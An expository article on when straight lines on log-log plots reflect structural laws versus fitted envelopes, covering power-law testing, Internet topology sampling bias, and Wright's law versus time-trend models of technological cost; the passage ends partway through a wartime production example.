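# Power-law trends in computing and technology: when a straight line on a log-log plot reflects a structural law and when it is only a fitted envelope

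## What a straight line on a log-log plot says

A power law is a relation between two quantities in which multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. It appears as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Engineers, economists and AI researchers have found many such lines, for example in the price of solar panels against the number ever made, and they tend to call them laws. Some of these lines follow from a mechanism and hold when someone deliberately changes the input, while others trace the best results of past years, with no guarantee that the next result will fall on the line. A forecaster needs to know which kind a line is, and the plot alone rarely shows this.

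### Two plots, one table

A power law has the form y = a·x^b, where b is the exponent and a, the prefactor, sets the overall level. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope b on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic. A base-10 logarithm counts factors of ten (the logarithm of 1,000 is 3), so the step from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic axis is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

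An exponential is a different relation, y = a·e^(k·x), where e is the constant 2.718… and k sets the rate. *Adding* a fixed amount to x multiplies y by a fixed factor, just as each added year multiplies money at compound interest. An exponential is straight on a semi-log plot, which has a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary horizontal one.

The table takes the power law y = x² and the exponential y = 2^x through both plots, with base-10 logarithms.

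| x | log x | y = x² | log of x² | y = 2^x | log of 2^x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 16 | 1.20 | 16 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 64 | 1.81 | 256 | 2.41 |
| 16 | 1.20 | 256 | 2.41 | 65,536 | 4.82 |

On the log-log plot, each row lies 0.30 further to the right than the row above. The power law climbs by 0.60 each time, so its slope is always 2. The exponential climbs by 0.30, then 0.60, 1.20 and 2.41, so it curves upwards. On the semi-log plot, the horizontal steps are 1, 2, 4 and 8 units long. The exponential climbs by 0.30 per unit, so it is a straight line. The power law still climbs by 0.60 per step, but it flattens out because the steps get longer.

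Between x = 2 and x = 4 the two formulas give nearly the same values (9 and 8 at x = 3), so slightly noisy measurements from that range alone could fit either. Altmann (2024) points out in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. The usual rule of thumb is therefore to require a straight line over more than two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100. The table covers only a factor of 16 in x, so it does not meet this standard.

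The exponential in the table also has a natural unit, the fixed interval of x over which it doubles, while a power law has no such interval. Switching from metres to centimetres changes a power law's prefactor, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

### The exponent as a rate of exchange

The exponent b relates proportional changes in the two quantities. Multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by 10^b, whatever the starting point.

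| Exponent b | Ten times the input multiplies the output by | Input needed to double or halve the output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.4 times, to double |
| 1 | 10 | 2 times, to double |
| −0.5 | 0.32 | 4 times, to halve |
| −0.05 | 0.89 | about 1,000,000 times, to halve |

A slope of 1 means that two quantities are proportional, so ten times the flour makes ten times the bread. A slope of −0.5 relates an opinion poll's sampling error to the number of people questioned, so halving the error requires four times as many people. With a slope of −0.05, a tenfold increase in one quantity reduces the other by 11 per cent. Neural scaling laws, which relate an AI model's prediction error to the resources used to train it, can have slopes about that shallow.

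A line with slope −0.05 can be perfectly straight, but halving the output still takes about a million times the input. If the true slope is −0.06, it takes about 100,000 times the input, so an error of 0.01 in the slope changes the required input about tenfold. Dodds (2024), in *Scaling*, a set of university lecture slides, warns students that measuring exponents is "a hairy business".

### Structural laws and fitted envelopes

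A structural law is a relation whose form follows from a stated mechanism and which holds, within stated conditions, when someone deliberately changes the input. For example, the area of a square is its side length raised to the power 2. The exponent follows from the definition of area, so nobody needs to measure squares to find it. If a tiler orders tiles with sides twice as long, each tile has four times the area. This holds only if the shape stays the same. A tile that is twice as long but no wider has only twice the area.

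A fitted envelope is a line fitted along the best results of a changing set of systems. It describes how those results changed in the past but doesn't explain why. For example, the world record for the mile fell from John Paul Jones's 4:14.4 in 1913 to Hicham El Guerrouj's 3:43.13 in 1999. Plotted against the year, a straight line between those two points falls by about 0.36 seconds a year. It looks like a law because its value for May 1954 is 3:59.5, a tenth of a second from the 3:59.4 with which Roger Bannister broke four minutes that month.

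Extending the line to July 2026 gives a mile record of 3:33.3. Josh Kerr set a new record that month, and World Athletics' notice of November 2026, *Ratified*, gives his time as 3:42.66. The record had improved by less than half a second in 27 years. Shortly after the year 2600, the line reaches a mile time of zero. A logarithmic vertical axis removes that absurdity, because a constant percentage fall never reaches zero, but it only moves the 2026 forecast to 3:34.1. The forecast fails because no mechanism links the year to running speed. The year stands in for tracks, shoes, training, prize money and the number of people who take up running, and the trend in each of these can change.

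Much of what people call a law sits somewhere between the square and the mile. Dodds works through a case from anatomy, which Zhang and Sejnowski published in 2000: across mammals, the volume W of white matter (the brain's wiring) grows as the volume G of grey matter to the power 1.23. Part of that number comes from geometry:

- Grey matter is a folded sheet, so its volume is its surface S times its thickness T.
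- The volume of the wiring is proportional to S, through which the fibres pass, times their average length L.
- Fibre length grows with the width of the brain, so G grows as L³.

Eliminating S and L leaves W proportional to G^(4/3)/T. Measurements show that the thickness T grows roughly as G^0.10, so W grows roughly as G^1.23, because 4/3 minus 0.10 is about 1.23. The packing argument explains the 4/3 but not the measured 0.10.

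Calling a relation a "law" does not show where it falls on this range. Altmann, who reviews such regularities across the sciences, uses "statistical law" for any simple function that has been proposed for many observations in different settings and plays an important role in a theory, whether or not it is true. He contrasts these laws with Newton's law of gravitation, under which it is impossible for two masses not to attract each other. Under a well-known rule for cities, a country's second-largest city has half the population of its largest. Australia's two largest cities are about equal in population, but researchers often treat this as a peculiarity of Australia and keep the rule.

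### Why a forecaster has to care

If a straight line reflects a structural law, we can extend it beyond the data for as long as the law's conditions hold. A fitted envelope has no stated conditions, so we can't tell in advance where the trend will stop holding.

Extrapolating straight lines has produced failed forecasts in running. In 1992 two physiologists, Whipp and Ward, drew straight lines through running records and predicted that the fastest women would overtake the fastest men in the marathon in 1998. Rohrer (2024) explains in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap* that the women's line was so steep because women gained more chances to compete and to earn money from running during the 1970s and early 1980s. Improvement in the women's record slowed abruptly in the 1980s, before the forecast appeared. In July 2026 the governing body, World Athletics, confirmed marathon records of 1:59:30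 for men and 2:15:41 for women in a women-only race (*Ratified*).

In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (2004), Tatem, Guerra and colleagues fitted straight lines to a century of winning times in the Olympic 100 metres. The lines fit fairly well, accounting for 88 and 79 per cent of the variation. They cross in 2156, when the women's winning time would be 8.079 seconds and the men's 8.098. The 95 per cent interval for the crossing runs from 2064 to 2788, and it covers only uncertainty about where the lines lie, not the possibility that the trends will stop being straight. Rohrer points out that Whipp and Ward assumed that *speed* improves linearly, while Tatem and colleagues assumed that *time* does, and these cannot both be right because time is distance divided by speed.

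A curve that levels off is a more sensible shape for human performance. *The Citius End* (Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues, 2008) fitted a series of flattening curves to 3,263 world records and estimated that records had reached 99 per cent of their limits. These curves are still envelopes, because the limits are also estimated from past records.

A straight line on a log-log plot also may not predict how the output will respond when someone changes the input. *World-record envelopes* (Yinger, 2026) plots record speed against race distance, rather than year, for 13 men's events from 100 metres to the marathon. One of the curves it fits is a power law with an exponent of −0.116, which accounts for 92 per cent of the variation (Yinger's preferred curve accounts for 97). Under this power law, record speed falls by 23 per cent when the distance grows tenfold, but a given runner who moves up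 to a race ten times as long will not necessarily slow by that amount. In mathematics an envelope is a curve that touches every member of a family of curves, and here each member is one athlete's best speeds over different distances. Moving along the envelope means switching from a sprinter to a miler and then to a marathon runner, whereas a sprinter who ran the longer races would slow by more. Yinger criticises earlier studies for drawing conclusions about human physiology from the envelope, when part of its slope comes from the change of athlete.

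The two standard formulas for technological progress differ on just this point. Wright's law, or the experience curve, goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture:

unit cost = a·(cumulative production)^(−b)

Cumulative production is the number of units ever made. The line is straight on a log-log plot, and with b = 0.32, for example, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fifth. The generalised Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore's observation about the number of transistors on a chip, and makes cost depend on the date t alone:

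unit cost = a·e^(−m·t)

This line is straight on a semi-log plot. Farmer and Lafond (2015) stress in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the rate m differs from one technology to the next. For a measure of performance instead of cost, the minus sign becomes a plus.

Suppose a government pays for enough factories to double the cumulative production of some device within a year. If Wright's law is a structural law with b = 0.32, the programme causes the device's cost to fall by 20 per cent. If the generalised Moore's law is correct instead, the cost falls by the same amount as it would have without the programme. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, describe progress under the second formula as "inexorable", because the formula contains nothing that anyone controls. For a forecast of business as usual, the choice between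 the two may hardly matter. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, find the time trend just as good for that purpose and more convenient. Wright's law is useful for policy only if experience causes the fall in cost, which a good fit to past prices does not establish.

At least five processes can put data on a straight log-log line, and several may be at work in the same dataset:

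- A mechanism can tie the output to a power of the input, as geometry ties area to length.
- Two quantities that each change exponentially with time trace out a power law when someone plots one against the other and leaves time out.
- Picking only the record holders from a changing crowd of systems can produce a smooth edge that no single system follows.
- A mixture of simpler curves, such as exponentials with different rates, can add up to something very close to a power law.
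- Choices of sampling and plotting, such as a short range of data or a running total that can only rise, can make a line look straighter than the underlying relation is.

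## What fitting a line to logarithms can and cannot establish

Asking which process produced a straight line makes sense only once we know that the data follow one. How to check this depends on what is on the axes, because people use "power law" for two different claims.

A power-law relation connects two quantities, x and y, while a power-law distribution describes how often each size of a single quantity occurs. The rule about a country's second-largest city is one case of a pattern that the physicist Felix Auerbach found in early twentieth-century Germany, where the r-th largest city had about 1/r of the largest city's population. Dresden, then sixth, had 1/6.22 of Berlin's population, as Altmann notes. This pattern is a distribution, since the data are one list of populations and there is no input to change. A century later, researchers found that the economic output of US cities grows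 roughly as population to the power 1.12, which is a relation between two lists. Sornette (2007), in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, stresses that relations and distributions are different, although the same physical mechanism can sometimes produce both.

### Testing a distribution

In a power-law distribution, the frequency of values near x is proportional to x^(−α), usually only above some lower cutoff x_min. The share of values above the cutoff that exceed x is (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)). With α = 2.5, for example, about one in 32 of these values is more than ten times the cutoff.

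The traditional way to find the exponent α is to draw a histogram on log-log axes and fit a straight line to it by least squares. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, tried this on 10,000 artificial numbers from a distribution with α = 2.5. The line gave 1.39, with a calculated error of only 0.05. Much of the inaccuracy comes from the far end of the histogram, where a bin may hold a single value. The logarithm of such a small count fluctuates a lot, but the fit gives that bin as much weight as one with thousands of values.

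Their own method starts with maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For n values above the cutoff, the formula is:

α = 1 + n / [sum of ln(x_i / x_min)]

For the five values 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10, with a cutoff of 1, the natural logarithms add up to 4.97, so α is 1 + 5/4.97, or about 2.0. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, which is 0.45 here, so five values give only a very rough estimate of the exponent. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50. On the 10,000 artificial numbers, the formula gave 2.50 with an error of 0.02.

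The next step is to choose the cutoff. If it is too low, the fit includes data that do not follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit discards data that do. For each possible cutoff, the method fits α to the data above it and measures the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the share of real values up to each size and the share that the fitted power law predicts. The method then selects the cutoff with the smallest distance.

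Any data set has a best-fitting power law, even if the fit is terrible, so the third step tests whether the gap between the data and the fit is larger than chance would produce. A computer generates about 2,500 artificial data sets, drawing values above the cutoff from the fitted power law and values below it from the real data. It then fits a power law to each artificial set from scratch and measures the gap between that set and its own fit. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data. Refitting each set is essential because the real data were also compared with a curve fitted to them.

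Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A higher p-value does not confirm the power law. When they drew samples of 100 numbers from two distributions that are not power laws, the samples typically passed the test.

The last step is to compare the power law with its rivals. The main ones are these:

| Form | Frequency proportional to | Shape on a log-log plot |
|---|---|---|
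| Power law | x^(−α) | Straight |
| Exponential | e^(−λx) | Bends down sharply |
| Stretched exponential | x^(β−1)·e^(−λx^β) | Bends down slowly if β is small |
| Lognormal | (1/x)·e^(−(ln x − μ)²/2σ²) | A parabola, almost straight if σ is large |
| Truncated power law | x^(−α)·e^(−λx) | Straight at first, then drops away |

The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve. On a log-log plot, the slope of the quantity's distribution changes by 2.3/σ² for each factor of ten in x, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If σ is 5, the slope changes by only 0.09 per factor of ten, which is too little to see in a noisy plot. The stretched exponential is just as hard to rule out. Sornette shows that it can approximate a power law arbitrarily closely over any finite range.

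For each pair of candidates, the method divides the probability of the data under the first by their probability under the second and takes the logarithm. A positive result favours the first candidate and a negative result the second. Chance variation in the sample can flip the sign, so the comparison has its own p-value. Here a *low* p-value means the sign is reliable, and a high one means the data cannot separate the two candidates. The truncated power law needs a modified test because it includes the pure power law as a special case and so never fits worse.

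The choice of curve matters most for extrapolation, because two curves that agree over the whole range of the data can give very different frequencies for an earthquake larger than any on record.

### What happened to 24 supposed power laws

Clauset and colleagues applied the method to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the first test, with p-values at or above the threshold. The seven that failed were the sizes of web downloads, earthquakes, links to web sites, visits to web sites, wildfires, the wealth of the richest Americans and the chemical network of a bacterium. The table gives the overall verdict on seven of the 24.

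| Data set | Values | Values above cutoff | α | p | Support for a power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in *Moby Dick* | 18,855 | 2,958 | 1.95 | 0.49 | Good |
| Populations of US cities | 19,447 | 580 | 2.37 | 0.76 | Moderate |
| Deaths in wars, 1816–1980 | 115 | 70 | 1.7 | 0.20 | Moderate |
| Solar flares | 12,773 | 1,711 | 1.79 | 1.00 | Only if truncated |
| Californian earthquakes | 19,302 | 11,697 | 1.64 | 0.00 | Only if truncated |
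| Links to web sites | 241,428,853 | 28,986 | 2.34 | 0.00 | Only if truncated |
| Richest Americans | 400 | 302 | 2.3 | 0.00 | None |

The solar flare data have the highest possible p-value on the power-law test, but a truncated power law fits them clearly better, so passing that test is not enough. Only the words in *Moby Dick* were rated "good", and even for them the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). The method excluded the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the web downloads, which also failed the power-law test.

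The result of a test also depends on the sample size. With data on seventy wars, a test can detect only a gross departure from a power law, but with data on tens of thousands of web sites, it can detect a tiny one. Altmann points out that in large databases, deviations from such laws are always statistically significant. A failed test therefore shows that the law is not exact, but the law may still be a good approximation. Passing a test on a small sample is even less informative, because the test could have missed anything but a gross departure.

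### Testing a relation

Least squares is a reasonable way to fit a line to paired x and y values if the scatter around the line is random and about equally wide all along it. Researchers usually report the quality of the fit as R-squared, the share of the variation in log y that the line accounts for. A high R-squared is weak evidence for a power law, because almost any curve that keeps rising or keeps falling lies fairly close to some straight line. Two series that both grow steadily over time will also give a high R-squared, whether or not one affects the other.

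A formula with no noise in it makes the problem clear:

y = 1 + 4x^(−0.5)

In the equation y = 1 + 4x^−0.5, the second term is a power law with exponent −0.5, and the 1 is a constant floor that y approaches but never reaches. At x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, y is 5, 2.26, 1.40 and 1.13. If we plot log y against log x without subtracting the floor, the average slope is −0.34 from x = 1 to 10, −0.21 from 10 to 100 and −0.09 from 100 to 1,000, and it is never −0.5. At any point, the apparent slope is the true exponent multiplied by the share of y that lies above the floor. That share is 80 per cent at x = 1 but only 11 per cent at x = 1,000.

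A straight line fitted to the four points has a slope of −0.22 and an R-squared of 0.94. Fitted to the first three points alone, it has an R-squared of 0.98. The four-point line predicts that y will fall to 0.22 at x = 1,000,000, but the true value is 1.004. The two end points lie above the line and the two middle points lie below it, a warning sign that R-squared does not capture. Comparing the slopes over each tenfold increase in x would also have revealed the bend.

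Subtracting the floor before taking logarithms restores the straight line, but only if the estimate of the floor is correct. The table shows the slopes that result from different estimates.

| Step in x | No floor | Floor of 0.9 | Floor of 1 (true) | Floor of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | −0.34 | −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| 10 to 100 | −0.21 | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.59 |
| 100 to 1,000 | −0.09 | −0.34 | −0.50 | −1.05 |

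Over the first factor of ten on the horizontal axis, the guessed floor hardly affects the slope. By the third, an error of 0.1 changes the slope to −0.34 if the guess is too low or −1.05 if it is too high. In practice, researchers have to estimate the floor, prefactor and exponent together from the data. When the range is short or the measurements are noisy, a higher floor with a steeper exponent can fit about as well as a lower floor with a shallower one, which is one reason fits to AI loss curves can be ambiguous.

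The best protection is a wide range of data. Sornette's stricter version of the two-decade rule of thumb requires two to three decades on *both* axes and an explanation for the departures from the line at either end. In the example, x covers three decades but y covers only about two thirds of one. The rule is nearly impossible to satisfy for shallow relations, because with a slope of −0.05, y covers two decades only if x covers forty.

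### The power laws of the Internet

The Internet is a good test case because researchers have argued since 1999 about whether one of its best-known power laws is real. Its routers, the machines that pass data along, belong to thousands of networks called autonomous systems, each run separately by an organisation such as an Internet provider or a university. Researchers can therefore map either the links between routers or the links between autonomous systems. On either map, a node's degree is the number of links it has.

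In *On Power-Law Relationships of the Internet Topology*, Faloutsos, Faloutsos and Faloutsos (1999) studied three maps of autonomous systems from November 1997 to December 1998, during which the network grew by 45 per cent. They plotted the number of nodes with each degree on log-log axes and found lines with slopes of −2.15, −2.16 and −2.20. A map of 3,888 routers that Pansiot and Grad compiled in 1995 gave a slope of −2.48. All the correlation coefficients were above 0.96. Faloutsos and colleagues warned that their sample was too limited to generalise from, but also suggested that the law describes a fundamental property of the network.

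They fitted these lines by least squares and left out the few nodes with the highest degrees. This removed the far tail, where a power law differs most from alternative distributions. They also presented a second law relating a node's degree to its rank, which *A Note on Power-Laws of Internet Topology* shows is mathematically equivalent to the first. If the number of nodes with a given degree falls with exponent −α, then degree should fall with rank with exponent −1/(α − 1). For the November 1997 map, this predicts −0.87, and the measured value was −0.81. For the router map, it predicts −0.68, but the measured value was −0.48. A clean power law would not produce such a large gap, so the router data were less regular than the high correlations suggested.

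The router map had a more serious problem, which no curve-fitting test can detect. Researchers can't get a list of a router's neighbours directly from the router, so they use traceroute, a program that reports the routers along the path from one computer to another. They run it from a few sources to many destinations and combine the paths into a map.

Lakhina, Byers and colleagues (2002), in *Sampling Biases in IP Topology Measurements*, simulated this on a network of 100,000 nodes. They linked the nodes at random, so the degrees clustered around an average of 15 and did not follow a power law. They then traced the shortest paths from one source to 1,000 destinations and kept only the links on those paths. The degrees in the resulting map closely resembled a power law and were much like those in the 1995 router map. With five or ten sources, the map still had a misleading long tail.

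Lakhina and colleagues traced the apparent power law to missing links. They had first suspected that shortest paths favour well-connected nodes, but the nodes in the sample had ordinary degrees in the full network. Close to the source, the paths fan out and use most of a node's links. Further away, a node with 15 links may lie on a single path, so only two of its links appear on the map. The map therefore contains a few nodes with many visible links and many nodes with one or two. A sample from a network that did have a power law also looked like a power law, so the team could not tell the two networks apart by the straight line on the sampled map. They also developed tests for this bias and found strong evidence of it in several well-known Internet data sets.

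Clauset and Moore later proved the effect mathematically for random networks with a single source, in *Traceroute sampling makes random graphs appear to have power law degree distributions*. Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues extended the result to a wide class of networks in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling*. In their most extreme example, every node has the same degree, yet the traceroute map still appears to follow a power law.

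These proofs do not show that the Internet's power law is an artefact of sampling. The false power law has an exponent close to 1, whereas the slope for the router map was −2.48. The false power law also ends at the true degree of the nodes, because sampling in this idealised model can miss links but not add false ones. According to *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007), later simulations persuaded some researchers that a map made from enough sources can at least show whether a network has a heavy tail.

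Real traceroute data can contain false links, however. In *Mathematics and the Internet* (2009), Willinger, Alderson and Doyle argued that the data were never fit for measuring degrees. Traceroute reports the addresses of a router's connections, and each router has several, so one router can appear on the map as many. Some providers also carry traffic through equipment that traceroute cannot see. Routers on opposite sides of that equipment then seem to be direct neighbours, so the map shows hubs that do not exist.

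Willinger and colleagues also criticized the broader theory of "scale-free" networks, in which the number of links per node follows a power law. In the best-known model, by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces a few central hubs, and theorists concluded that the Internet would survive random failures but fall apart if someone attacked the hubs. The critics replied on engineering grounds that a router's total capacity is limited, so it can handle a few fast links or many slow ones. The routers with many links therefore sit at the edge of the network, where they collect traffic from customers, while the core consists of routers with a few very fast links. Destroying a router at the edge cuts off its customers but leaves the core working.

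The evidence for autonomous systems is better. The three maps from 1997 and 1998 came from the routing tables that these networks exchange, so the traceroute results do not apply to them directly, although routing tables miss links too. In *Power Laws and the AS-Level Internet Topology* (2003), Siganos, Faloutsos and colleagues found that the pattern had lasted five years and that the degree exponent had varied by less than 10 per cent. When Clauset and colleagues tested a map of 22,688 autonomous systems from May 2006, they obtained an exponent of 2.12, close to the original estimates, and the power law passed their goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.29). But it described only the 770 or so best-connected systems, about 3 per cent of the total. A truncated power law fitted better, and the lognormal remained possible. They did not correct for biased sampling, and their method cannot detect it because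 it takes the data as given.

In 2019 Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset extended this kind of testing to nearly 1,000 networks, including social, biological and technological ones. They reported in *Scale-free networks are rare* that only 4 per cent met the strictest standard, and that a lognormal fitted most networks at least as well as a power law. Barabási objected that the test required a pure power law, which theory predicts only for the simplest models of growth. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019) with a looser definition that allows a power law multiplied by a slowly changing function, such as a logarithm, so that only the far tail has to approach a straight line. By this definition scale-free networks are not rare. But it is harder to refute, because it describes what happens as degrees grow without limit, and every real network is finite.

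The two sides disagree mostly about what "scale-free" should mean. Altmann likewise traces the long-running controversies over such laws to differences in method and interpretation more than to new findings. Clauset and colleagues note that an engineer who plans for rare overloads may only need to know that the tail is heavy. Whether the tail follows a power law matters much more to someone who wants to infer how a network grew, but even a perfect power law would not be enough for that. Sornette lists fourteen mechanisms that produce power-law distributions, some of them variants of one another, and preferential attachment is only one. He therefore asks that a proposed mechanism also make other testable predictions, and Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter likewise demand a credible mechanism as well as a good fit.

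## Wright's law and the problem of two exponentials

Wright's law has a believable mechanism, because people who build the same thing many times get better at it, and it closely fits the cost history of many products. But the same straight line would appear on a log-log plot even if practice had no effect on cost, as long as cost and output both changed at steady percentage rates.

### Wright's aircraft and the learning rate

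Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an American aircraft maker, when he published his 1936 study. His claim concerned only one model of aeroplane built in one plant. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) gives his exponents as about 1/3 for aeroplane production and 0.0732 for raw materials.

Exponents are hard to picture, so people usually quote the learning rate, which is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production:

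learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Engineers call a learning rate of 20 per cent (b = 0.32) an "80 per cent curve", because each doubling cuts the cost to 80 per cent of its previous level. Wright's figure for raw materials corresponds to a learning rate of only 5 per cent. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero, according to *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), because their costs have hardly fallen over the long run.

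Suppose labour makes up 80 per cent of the cost of the first aeroplane and materials 20 per cent, and Wright's two exponents apply. The first doubling then cuts the total cost by 17 per cent, but the tenth cuts it by only 12 per cent, because by then the materials cost more than the labour. A sum of two power laws with different exponents is not a power law, so the line for total cost bends, but so slowly that the bend can be hard to see in scattered data.

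It also matters which cost is on the vertical axis. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967), Wright's hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far. If that average falls as n^(−b), the total cost of n aeroplanes grows as n^(1−b), and the n-th aeroplane costs about (1 − b) times the average, or 68 per cent of it when b = 0.32. The lines for average cost and unit cost have the same slope once n is large, so they give the same learning rate, but confusing them leads to a large error in the estimated cost of the next aeroplane.

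Others coined the term "learning curve". Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright avoided the term and offered three explanations for the pattern, and that military buyers had been using the idea for at least a decade. The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, later extended it from labour in one factory to the whole cost of a product. The firm recalled in *The Experience Curve* (1973) that costs had fallen at strikingly different rates for colour and black-and-white television parts, although the same workers made both in the same factory. Different positions on a cost curve could explain this, and semiconductor prices then supplied the main evidence.

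This extension made the law much more useful but much harder to interpret. As an industry's cumulative production grows, so do its research spending, the size of its factories and the number of ideas it has borrowed from other industries, all of which can lower costs. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that fitting a curve with production as its only input will attribute the effects of research to production experience.

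### How two exponentials make a power law

The other causes do not even have to be connected with production. Lafond and colleagues credit Devendra Sahal with pointing out in 1979 that an exponential fall in cost and an exponential rise in production automatically give Wright's law. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Let cost fall with time as c = c₀·e^(−m·t), and let annual output grow as q₀·e^(g·t). If output has grown at this rate for long enough, cumulative output is Z = (q₀/g)·e^(g·t), which grows at the same rate g.
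2. Solve the second relation for time, which gives t = (1/g)·ln(g·Z/q₀).
3. Put this into the formula for cost. The result is c = c₀·(g·Z/q₀)^(−m/g).

Cost is now a power of cumulative output with exponent −m/g, and the other constants go into the prefactor.

If a device's cost falls by 20 per cent a year while its output grows by 40 per cent a year, then m = −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and g = ln 1.4 = 0.336, so the exponent is −0.66 and the learning rate is 37 per cent. The doubling time gives the same answer, because cumulative output doubles every 2.06 years and the cost falls by 37 per cent in that time.

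The derivation uses only the two rates, so plotting the device's cost against cumulative sales of an unrelated product that also grew by 40 per cent a year would give the same slope and the same "learning rate".

Real products often come close to this. If both trends are steady, the annual rate of cost decline should equal the Wright exponent multiplied by the growth rate of cumulative output. Nagy and colleagues found that this holds very well for most technologies, and Lafond and colleagues obtained the same result with a different statistical model. This is also why the two formulas tend to forecast about equally well.

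The two readings predict different costs when output growth changes. Suppose growth in the device's annual output drops to 10 per cent a year. Cumulative output is then 3.5 times the latest year's output, so it grows by 31 per cent in the next year, and its growth rate falls only gradually towards 10 per cent. The table shows each formula's predictions, with cost set to 100 when growth slows.

| Years since the slowdown | Growth of cumulative output that year | Fall in cost that year, Wright's law | Cost, Wright's law | Cost, time trend |
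|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 17% | 83 | 80 |
| 5 | 19% | 11% | 49 | 33 |
| 10 | 14% | 8% | 30 | 11 |
| 20 | 11% | 7% | 14 | 1 |

Under Wright's law, the annual fall in cost eventually settles at about 6 per cent, while under the time trend it stays at 20 per cent. Ordinary price fluctuations can hide the difference after one year, but after ten years the cost forecast by Wright's law is nearly three times the one forecast by the time trend.

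Some evidence favours the time trend in technologies where production and cost did not both follow steady exponentials. Lafond and colleagues cite one study that found significant improvement in technologies with hardly any accumulated production, and another in which costs kept falling exponentially although experience did not grow exponentially. The second study measured experience by patents per year, which only loosely represent production.

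Neither formula can explain the construction costs of American coal-fired power stations. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that these costs per kilowatt fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Cumulative construction and time only increase, so a formula based on either one, with a fixed exponent or rate, cannot predict a fall followed by a rise. Pollution controls account for at least part of the reversal.

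### One slope, several causes

The cost and output trends, treated so far as independent, are linked in most markets because cheaper goods sell more. A falling price can therefore produce an experience curve by raising production, whereas Wright's law assumes that growing production lowers the cost.

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, set out the consequences for the economic models that governments use in energy and climate policy. In a simplified form of his argument, costs fall at a rate m that has two parts:

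m = u + b·g

Here b is the true effect of experience, g is the growth rate of cumulative output, and u is the rate at which costs would fall without any experience of making this product. Buyers respond to the price:

g = d + ε·m

In this second equation, d is the growth of demand at a constant price and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. (The equations assume that price follows cost and that all the rates are steady.)

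An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output measures a slope of size m/g. Dividing the first equation by g gives m/g = b + u/g, so the slope overstates the effect of experience whenever u is positive. Suppose costs fall at 5 per cent a year and output grows at 10 per cent, both as continuous rates. The measured slope is −0.5, but every row of the table fits these figures exactly.

| Role of experience | Fall in cost from other causes (u) | True exponent (b) | Effect on cost if a government doubles cumulative production |
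|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% a year | 0 | None |
| Partial | 3% a year | 0.2 | Down 13% |
| Sole cause | 0 | 0.5 | Down 29% |

In every row, demand at a constant price grows at 5 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1, so half of the growth in output comes from the falling price. In the first row, cost affects production with no effect in the other direction, but the analyst would still report a learning rate of 29 per cent.

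Economists call this an identification problem. The price history gives two numbers, m and g, but the model has four unknowns, u, b, d and ε. More years of the same steady growth would make the estimates of m and g more precise but would not help separate the four unknowns. An energy model that attributes the whole slope to experience will overstate how much early purchases of a technology reduce its later cost.

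Adding time to the regression alongside experience usually fails to separate their effects, because cumulative production smooths out the ups and downs of annual production. Lafond and colleagues calculated the size of this smoothing for production that grows at a randomly varying rate. If annual production grows by about 10 per cent a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as that of annual production. The logarithm of cumulative production is then almost a straight line in time, which leaves little basis for distinguishing the effect of experience from that of time.

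Leaving time out of the regression is no safer. Thompson simulated products whose costs depended only on time and on random shocks that persisted from one period to the next. When buyers responded to price, the regressions showed an effect of experience that did not exist.

### A war as a natural experiment

To separate the causes, researchers need production to change abruptly for reasons that have little to do with cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production during the Second World War. Orders followed military needs, and production rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Price was one of 12 criteria for awarding contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 the government had cut the list to three and dropped price. A 1943 procurement review stated that contracts were to be judged by whether they helped win the war,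 rather than by low costs.

Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. On log-log axes, they formed a nearly straight line against cumulative production. This shows that a high rate of production was not what kept the hours falling. It does not rule out a time trend, which would also have continued through the slump.

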